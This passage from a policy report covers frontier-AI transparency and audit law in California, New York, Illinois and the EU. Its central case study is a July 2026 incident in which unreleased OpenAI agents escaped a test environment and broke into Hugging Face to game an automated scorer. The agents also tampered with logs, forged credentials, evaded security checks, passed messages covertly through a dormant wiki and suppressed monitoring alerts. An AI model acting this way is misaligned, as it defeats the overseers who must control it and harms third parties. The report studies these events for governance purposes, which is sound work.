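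If a Californian university trained a model the size of the example, SB 53 would not exempt it for its academic purpose. The university might count as a large frontier developer, because the law measures gross revenue from all sources and a university with a big teaching hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. It would then need a framework and quarterly summaries, which a start-up with the same model would not need. New York and Illinois may treat public universities differently. Their definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which could exclude a public university, though it does not do so explicitly.

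### The first year of SB 53

Public evidence of how the law has worked is still limited. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents each year. Its report need not cover companies' summaries of risk from internal use, so the public may not learn even in general terms what companies have disclosed in them. New York and Illinois let their regulators report any information the regulators consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, but the first reports are not due until 2028 and 2029.

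The most detailed assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* by Scott Singer and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026). They report that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed. They still consider the law a critical first step, because officials need evidence about a fast-changing technology before they can write more specific rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point, for a similar reason.

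Much of the system is unfinished, however. The Carnegie study treats basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should prioritize incident reports. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

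Singer and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. For internal use, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The attorney general might obtain the test results behind a company's summary by suing, but would first need a reason to sue, most likely from a whistleblower or a visible accident.

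Another limit is that SB 53 did not cover the accidental break-in by OpenAI's unreleased model in July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told the outlet that the gap was a mistake.

Newsom now wants to restore some of what he vetoed. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommended that the state set minimum safety standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The proposal would require developers to give outside testers access to a model before they finished training it, whether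 or not they planned to release it.

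## Audits of developers, models and applications

Newsom's proposed independent testing has a precedent in Illinois, which will require independent audits from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from transparency to verification. An auditor inside a company could in principle examine a model that no customer has used, but whether that happens depends on whether the audit covers the developer, the model or an application built on it.

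### What an auditor needs

An auditor who has only a model card can check whether it is complete, but not whether it is accurate. To verify its accuracy, the auditor needs criteria to judge by, access to evidence, independence from the developer, and a model or process that stays the same long enough to examine.

The criteria depend on the kind of audit. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish compliance audits, which compare a developer or system with set rules, from risk audits, which examine in a more open-ended way how a system works and what could go wrong. They doubt that compliance audits alone can give enough assurance about language models, because the rules are still immature. Three years later, Brundage and colleagues still found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for the most advanced AI.

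An auditor's access determines what they can find. Someone who can only send questions to a public chatbot can count its errors, but cannot see its training data or the minutes of the meeting where managers approved its launch. Auditing a product can also require access to a research model that the company will never release. To learn the worst the product could do if its safeguards failed, auditors have to test a copy without those safeguards.

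Research models are hardest to audit because they keep changing. Suppose auditors spend three weeks testing the example model while only staff use it, and the researchers retrain it every Friday. When the auditors report, staff are using a version three retrainings newer than the one tested. The researchers may also have connected the model to new tools, which can make it more dangerous even if its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift" and warn that they can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

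A released model is easier to audit, since it usually has a version name and published documentation, and auditors can check that customers receive the version they tested. The difference is only one of degree, though, because companies also update released products without giving outside assessors early access. Mökander and colleagues note that developers continually retrain and re-upload some open models, which makes it unclear when to audit them.

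The company could freeze a copy of its research model for the auditors, but the findings would then apply only to that copy. The auditors could instead examine things that change slowly, such as who may approve a training run or give a model new permissions. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing governance once or twice a year, reviewing events such as training runs, releases and incidents, and using software to monitor a model's behaviour continuously. The outside assessment of OpenAI's July 2026 break-in is an example of a review prompted by an incident.

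### An internal audit before launch

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out while a product is in development. They designed it because outside audits usually happened after a system had harmed people, and outside auditors could seldom see more than its outputs. Most of the team worked at Google, and it included the researchers who led the model card and datasheet proposals.

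They illustrate the audit with an invented consultancy with two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger photo booth cameras, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. The audit has five stages.

1. **Scoping.** The product team gives the auditors a product requirements document, which states what the product is for. The auditors review whether that use fits the company's ethical principles and assess whom it could affect. They hardly touch the system itself at this stage.
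2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail and deciding which matter most. A false alarm from the child abuse tool could separate a family, while a missed case could leave a child in danger.
3. **Artifact collection.** Using a checklist, the auditors confirm that the development records exist, including a model card and a datasheet. If a document is missing, they can make the product team write it. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in its training data are 45 or younger.
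4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, concentrating on the failures they ranked highest. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the example, the smile detector performs worse for some under-represented groups.
5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles, agree on remedies with the engineers, and write a report based on a file of all the records. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and let customers switch the feature on themselves. The consultancy might delay or abandon the child abuse tool.

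Because the audit starts so early, it can stop a product before anyone uses it. But it requires a planned product, since the scoping stage needs a requirements document and the severity of a failure depends on the planned use. Raji and colleagues observe that an algorithm could identify cats or tumours, with very different risks.

While only staff use the example model, there may be no requirements document. The company could write one that treated its own researchers as the client. The other audit stages would then work fairly well, since internal auditors can inspect interim versions and question the people who use them, though rapid changes would still make the work harder. Raji and colleagues contrast AI development with aerospace and medical devices, where engineers work from written requirements and document each stage. They also don't settle how a company should choose which systems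 to audit, so the company might never audit its research model.

The framework's other weakness is that internal auditors lack independence. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that these auditors share the company's interests and that an audit could become an exercise in managing its reputation. They see internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. Relying too much on internal checks is dangerous even in aerospace, which they hold up as an example. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to excessive self-certification under commercial pressure.

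### Auditing in three layers

Mökander and colleagues want independent outsiders to audit language models at three levels, with the developer's cooperation. A governance audit examines the developer, a model audit examines the trained model before release, and an application audit examines each product built on it.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access | Can it reach a research model? |
|---|---|---|---|
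| Governance | Procedures, responsibilities and risk management | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data | Yes, through the developer's safeguards for unreleased projects |
| Model | What the trained model can do and where it fails | The model's parameters and its training data | Yes, if one version stays fixed, though the audit is meant to precede a release |
| Application | Whether a product is lawful and how it affects people | Often only inputs, outputs and public information | Only if staff use counts as an application |

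In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer's procedures can catch the risks of language models, documents how the developer built the model, and establishes who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to have full access, partly to evaluate safeguards on high-risk projects that companies prefer not to discuss publicly. Governance is therefore the most promising layer for auditing a research model, since the auditor can examine the rules for using the model even if it changes every week.

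A model audit has to assess a model before anyone knows all its uses, the same problem that makes the "intended use" section of a model card hard to complete. Mökander and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. Auditors can examine features that don't depend on a particular use, such as gaps in the training data, or test the model on many possible uses and combine the results. At a minimum, they would test how well the model performs, how well it handles unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract its training data, and how truthful it is. One truthfulness test has 817 questions in 38 subject areas. They caution that a high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialised field, and they accept that some risks, such as unjust discrimination, depend too much on context for a model audit to settle.

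In an application audit, auditors first check whether a product's purpose is lawful and consistent with what the model's developer intended, then measure the product's effects before and after launch. They report their findings to the developer, who can use them to improve the model. If staff use did not count as an application, nobody would collect this evidence about a research model, even if staff relied on it heavily.

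Mökander and colleagues recommend compulsory governance and model audits for companies "designing and disseminating" language models. Taken literally, this wording would exempt a company that designed a model but never shared it, even though a governance audit would suit such a company well.

### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that its audit requirement takes the state significantly further than California and New York. Mökander and colleagues cite a New York City law that requires independent audits when companies use AI in employment decisions, so DLA Piper (2026) goes too far in calling SB 315 the only AI law in the United States to require third-party audits. Illinois's audit requirement depends on who trained the model, whereas the city's depends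 on how the AI is used and would miss a research model that plays no part in employment decisions.

The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Because a company can qualify by starting to train a frontier model, it needs an audit even if it never releases the model.

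#### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risk to the state, and avoid misleading statements. Other sections cover registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. An auditor could therefore check whether a company followed the incident procedure in its own framework, but need not check whether it met the 72-hour deadline for reporting to the state.

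The audit covers the developer's compliance. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether it is safe. If a company commits to very little in its framework, the auditor could find that it complied fully even though its model was dangerous.

The audit still covers internal use, because Section 10 does. The auditor can check whether the company protected unreleased weights, carried out the reviews it had promised to do before extensive internal use, and summarised its risk assessments accurately. California has no such check on the summaries it receives, though in both states the company chooses which assessments to carry out.

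For the example model, the auditor would look mainly at the security of the weights during training, and at the internal reviews and summaries once staff began using the model. When sales began, the auditor would also look at the transparency report. If researchers retrained the model every week, the auditor could still check whether they had followed the framework each time, provided the company kept records.

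#### Access, independence and publication

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid notes or copies. The act doesn't specifically mention access to models or interviews with staff. An auditor who wanted to query an internal model might have to argue that the model counts as "materials".

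Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models. Detailed standards for auditing frontier AI do not yet exist, so auditors will have to adapt general ones.

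The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

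DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles the state to the unredacted report. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because the act exempts any they hold from public records requests. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. It is unclear when that period would start for a company that never deploys one, although a separate rule requires the company to keep any information it redacts for five years.

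The maximum penalty for skipping an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A thorough audit could cost about as much as the first fine, so the law depends partly on companies being reluctant to break it openly.

A developer could instead comply by following a federal law or guidance document that Illinois had designated as a substitute, but the substitute would also have to require independent audits. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit does not. DLA Piper reports that independent audits are under consideration at the federal level, citing a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

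### External evaluation and deeper audits

The EU's Code of Practice focuses on the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after a model reaches the market, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. An evaluator who tests a model may find a danger that Illinois's auditor, who checks only compliance, would miss. But an evaluator who sees only the model may not learn that staff use another version with fewer safeguards. It is also less certain when a company needs an evaluation for a model it keeps for internal use, because people dispute what counts as placing a model on the market.

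Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, partly to avoid "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a company's main product is safe but overlook a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research model or a tool with wider permissions. They propose four levels of audit, and auditors' ability to find a model that the company hasn't disclosed varies greatly between them.

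| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Could it reveal an undisclosed research model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | No |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Key systems in more depth, internal records, and staff in several departments | Unlikely, because the auditor assumes the company is not deceiving it |
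| 3: high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Yes, for major training runs, if records of computing use are adequate |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Yes, including relatively small hidden runs |

The higher levels rely partly on compute accounting, in which auditors compare the work a company's hardware has done with the work the company has declared. Suppose the hardware performed 5×10^26 operations in a year, and the company could account for only 3×10^26. The unexplained 2×10^26 operations would be enough to train the example model. Compute accounting is difficult because auditors must establish how the company used its hardware without simply trusting its records.

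In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. Audits at levels 1 and 2 could cover a research model that a company disclosed, but probably would not expose one that it hid. Illinois's law does not specify a level. The audit it requires covers much of the company, as a higher-level audit would, but an auditor might satisfy the law with a few weeks of interviews and reading.

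Market pressure is also least likely to produce audits of companies that do not release their models. Business customers and insurers may demand an audit before they rely on a product, but a company without products does not face that demand. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products, as one reason voluntary audits may not be enough.

### Cost, dependence and paperwork

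Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, because even a deep audit costs them little compared with training a model, but it is a more serious objection for small developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that a start-up that can't afford even a limited audit might abandon a product. Illinois's revenue threshold avoids this problem, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up with a powerful internal model.

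Companies may worry more about secrecy than about the audit fee, especially for unreleased work. Auditors could leak a new training method or expose weights to theft. Illinois's rules on reading documents at the company's premises are one way to limit these risks, and many industries already use similar arrangements. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

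Auditors' dependence on their clients is harder to solve. Auditors failed to stop large frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still want next year's contract. AI evaluators have another reason to be lenient, because they need companies' goodwill to get early access to future models. The risk is greater for research models, since no customer or journalist can use them and contradict a favourable report.

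Illinois's requirement that the lead auditor sign the report may help, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing. But the act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer. Other industries treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. That threshold would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing.

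Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues favour research into these options but do not choose one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They also want a body to accredit and inspect auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. Mökander and colleagues consider having a government agency do the audits, which could make them more independent and consistent but slower.

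The objection that auditors will check paperwork instead of risk applies directly to Illinois, where each company is audited mainly against a framework it writes itself. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this danger by letting auditors choose their own tests, widen an inquiry when they find a problem, and attack a system as a hostile user would. Raji and colleagues recommend asking engineers to describe how they assess a risk, because yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking.

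Even a compliance audit can uncover risk if the auditor looks beyond the documents. Suppose the company's framework requires a person to approve each change that the example model makes to company code. An auditor who compared the approvals with the record of changes could discover that staff had stopped checking the changes months ago.

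## The July 2026 break-in by an unreleased OpenAI research model

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the duties that begin at release did not apply to it.

### The incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of difficult exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents and left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products so it could see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked outside services.

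METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's request. They found that about 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents could already produce answers to the exercises without solving them properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

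Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. Only a few staff used the research model, for internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, running with reduced safeguards.

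OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking tests, which they decide not to stop | On-call staff |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and start repairs | Security staff |
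| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own tests with the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also delayed other training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

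### Whether the EU's incident duty applied

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Next Web argues that this duty may not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. Andrš warns that the Act may cover models used internally, but even then OpenAI could argue that it was only testing the model and that the Act exempts testing before release.

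The duty could still have applied because of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on that model executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, Article 55 covered it regardless of the research model's status.

The duty might also have applied if the research model shared its main pre-training run with a product, because the Commission would then count the two as one model. OpenAI says a second unreleased model, whose agents gained administrator access to the company's own systems on 19 July, belonged to the same family as Astra, its next commercial model, but had different later training. This suggests, but does not prove, that the second model and Astra shared a pre-training run.

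It is also unclear whether the incident was "serious" in the Act's sense. Nobody died, and the theft of code and credentials from a software platform is not obviously serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is broader. It covers cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

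Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the incident before it became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so the officials probably had no more than a day's notice. They did not say whether OpenAI had been legally obliged to tell them.

The same uncertainty surrounds the German wiki. OpenAI agents used the dormant site to pass messages to one another, posting about 18,000 times over two months. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet.

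### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53's incident duty would cover the research model only if it was a frontier model, which requires training on more than 10^26 operations. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training probably exceeded that threshold, but this is not certain. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

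Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, and the other is loss of control of a model. OpenAI lost control of its model, but the published accounts mention no injuries. Under the loss-of-control part of the definition, damage to computers alone does not make an event a critical safety incident, however extensive the damage.

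Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, so the agents' behaviour fits it well. But nothing OpenAI has described comes close to the definition's scale of 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The remaining kind, deception, is the most plausible. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

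Forlini reports that the agents tampered with logs of their own actions. They also used forged credentials on OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI could argue that the tampering targeted a test scorer, not a safety control. That argument is weaker for the forged credentials, which got the agents past real access restrictions. METR and Redwood also found that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding humans.

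The exclusion for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because the incident happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking skill, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI. On increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI has itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause a loss of control.

There is therefore a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the incident to California. But Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called its failure to cover the break-in a mistake, so he evidently reads the definition more narrowly. A company's lawyers could reasonably read it the same way.

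The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, would exclude more incidents from reporting than SB 53 does. The bill names the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only incidents that occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-in began in structured testing, so it could be exempt. SB 53's exclusion is better drafted because it depends on what the developer was testing for.

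### What OpenAI had to disclose and what it volunteered

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish anything specifically about the research model, because the company had not deployed it. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. OpenAI did owe California a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, and perhaps an incident report. Both are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot readily find out whether OpenAI sent them. Hugging Face could have filed its own report, since members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the state.

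Most of what the public knows therefore comes from disclosures that these AI laws did not clearly require. After its first statement, OpenAI published updates, gave a talk at a security conference on 5 August and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including their written reasoning.

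This is far more detail than any model card would contain, but OpenAI chose what to include. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their report does not assess how staff handled the earlier warnings. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the company gave the agents. Three days after the first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts were still asking how the models had got in and what they had accessed.

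OpenAI's description of the main model also changed. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", which suggests that a release was coming. A week later the company called it an internal prototype "never intended for public release". The difference matters in the EU, where a company that plans to sell a model has duties during training that may not apply to a model it plans to keep for internal use. Regulators would need internal records to check what OpenAI had intended.

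### Official responses

American officials have mostly relied on general investigative powers and older laws. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 demanding more information from OpenAI. The announcement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released", although OpenAI had not offered it to anyone.

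California opened an investigation in September and then served its own subpoena, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, though the state can also use unfair competition law against breaches of other statutes.

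Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI also pointed to its published reports.

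The complaint says OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's first statement says its own security team discovered the activity. The technical report partly reconciles these accounts. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own systems, and OpenAI established the link to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

The lawsuit also mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents ran on a frontier model, their behaviour may fit SB 53's deception category better than the July break-in does, because OpenAI was using them for work rather than only testing them.

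### Three gaps in the rules for internal models

Six months before the break-in, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the regulation of internal models: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing systems, and regulators' inability to see which models exist. They drew their argument from the texts of laws and proposals, so the incident is a useful test of it.

#### Unclear scope

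The dispute over Article 55 clearly illustrates the first gap. In California, the undefined word "extensively" causes a similar problem. Few employees used the research model, so its use was not extensive by headcount, but it may have been by the number of agents running at once.

The incident also shows a limit in Kwon and Casper's approach. They distinguish internal deployment, in which a system is already performing tasks and generating value for the company, from development. The hacking tests were closer to development, so a law that extended every release duty to internal deployment, as they define it, might still not cover a model that caused harm during testing.

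#### One-off assessment of changing systems

The evidence for the second gap is strong. OpenAI later found that agents had increasingly communicated without authorisation and probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. An assessment at the start of the run would have missed both increases.

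OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A safety result for the product would therefore have been a poor guide to how the same weights behaved in a test environment.

More frequent reports might not have solved this. A quarterly summary at the end of June could have mentioned the late-May observation and the 27 June alert, but SB 53 would have required OpenAI to include them only if it had already assessed the risk they posed. The leaders who handled the July response did not yet understand what the agents' communication meant.

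#### Regulators who cannot see what exists

Kwon and Casper warned that regulators might see only the eventual accident. This case fits that warning well, because the first sign visible outside OpenAI was the model's attack on another company.

But a duty to disclose would not have given regulators information that OpenAI itself had not yet put together. OpenAI did not know that its agents had entered Hugging Face until a week after the attack peaked, and its July responders did not appreciate the importance of what another team had seen in May. The same problem arose with the German wiki, where outside researchers discovered the agents' activity.

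### An unreleased model with published results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

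These figures describe the experiment but not how much computation OpenAI used to train the model, what tools and safeguards the model had, or how it performed in safety tests. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish that information with the manuscripts, because publishing a model's output does not count as deploying the model. In the EU, using the output might bring the system under the AI Act, but Article 53's documentation duties would still depend on whether the model was placed on the market.

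Documentation of the model matters little for the mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without knowing what produced it. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. But checking the proofs would not show whether the model had tried to get around restrictions while it worked.

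Publication revealed that the model existed and was exceptionally capable in at least one field, so a regulator would know to ask about it. Nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable reason to ask about the hacking prototype before July. A company that publishes its models' results therefore attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps both models and results secret, although the law may require the same documentation from both.

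### Whether documentation would have prevented the harm

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue for better security and incident reporting instead of documentation of research models. OpenAI did not need a model card to learn that the prototype might be good at hacking, because it was already testing how good it was. The break-in happened during the kind of evaluation that Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk. Legislators could increase the danger if they demanded more test results without also requiring secure test environments.

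OpenAI's findings support this argument. The company already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

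Incident reporting is a less certain remedy because reports often come too late. Suppose the law had treated the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July as reportable. California's 15-day limit would have allowed the company to wait until 20 July, a week after the main attack. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, while there was still time to intervene, but the regulator could have done so only if it had staff who could recognise the danger and act at once.

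A log of problems with the model, which a model card does not include, could have helped. If the team that noticed the problem in late May had recorded it there, and anyone restarting tests had been required to read the log, the July responders might have kept the tests switched off. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Publishing these records in full could teach attackers how to repeat a break-in, so confidential access like METR's and Redwood's would be safer.

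Requiring security instead of documentation also leaves open which models the duty should cover. Article 55's security requirement applies to the same models as its incident-reporting duty, so it may not have covered the prototype either. SB 53's provision on unreleased weights is about protecting them from people who might steal or alter them. In July nobody stole the weights, and Hugging Face was the company that needed protection.

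## Open-weight models, which are research outputs and usable products at once

Some developers publish their models' weights. The same files can then serve a biologist who studies how the model represents proteins, a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on it, and a criminal who wants help breaking into computers. The model is a research artefact for the biologist and part of a product for the start-up, so a law that separates research from products has to classify it before anyone knows who will use it.

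The developer also gives up most of its control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to copies on other people's machines, and nobody has to switch if it publishes a safer version. The size of the largest models limits the problem a little. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill more than a terabyte of memory. Few people own such hardware, so many will use Ergo through a hosting company that can monitor them, though a well-funded attacker can buy or rent the machines.

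### Open weights and open source

A model is "open weight" if people can download its weights. To be "open source", it also needs a licence that allows anyone to use, change and pass on the model for almost any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, further expects developers to share their training code and detailed information about the training data. Many open-weight models meet neither requirement.

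Amazon's Ergo is an example. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), the licence lets people run, modify and redistribute the model for free, subject to an acceptable use policy. But a company needs a separate agreement with Amazon to offer Ergo as a model service if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. KIberblick considers the licence generous but not open source. Amazon (2026) accurately calls the model "fully open-weights".

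### What the EU waives for open-source models

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Under Article 53(2), the provider of a qualifying model does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for businesses that build on the model. Under Article 54(6), a provider outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

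The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, has already been very transparent. But the weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright, so the Act keeps its two duties on training data and copyright.

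To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must not make money from access to it. The developer must also explain what the model can and cannot do and how to build it into a system. The guidelines give many examples of acceptable and unacceptable terms.

| Licence term or business practice | Can the model still qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
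| Users must share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| The developer verifies who its users are, for safety | Yes, if it does not discriminate unfairly |
| The licence bans specific uses that pose a significant risk to safety or rights | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and objective |
| The developer sells optional support or a premium version | Yes |
| Research or other non-commercial use only | No |
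| Extra licence needed above a certain number of users | No |
| Separate licence needed for particular commercial uses | No |
| Access only through the developer's own website, with fees or advertising | No |

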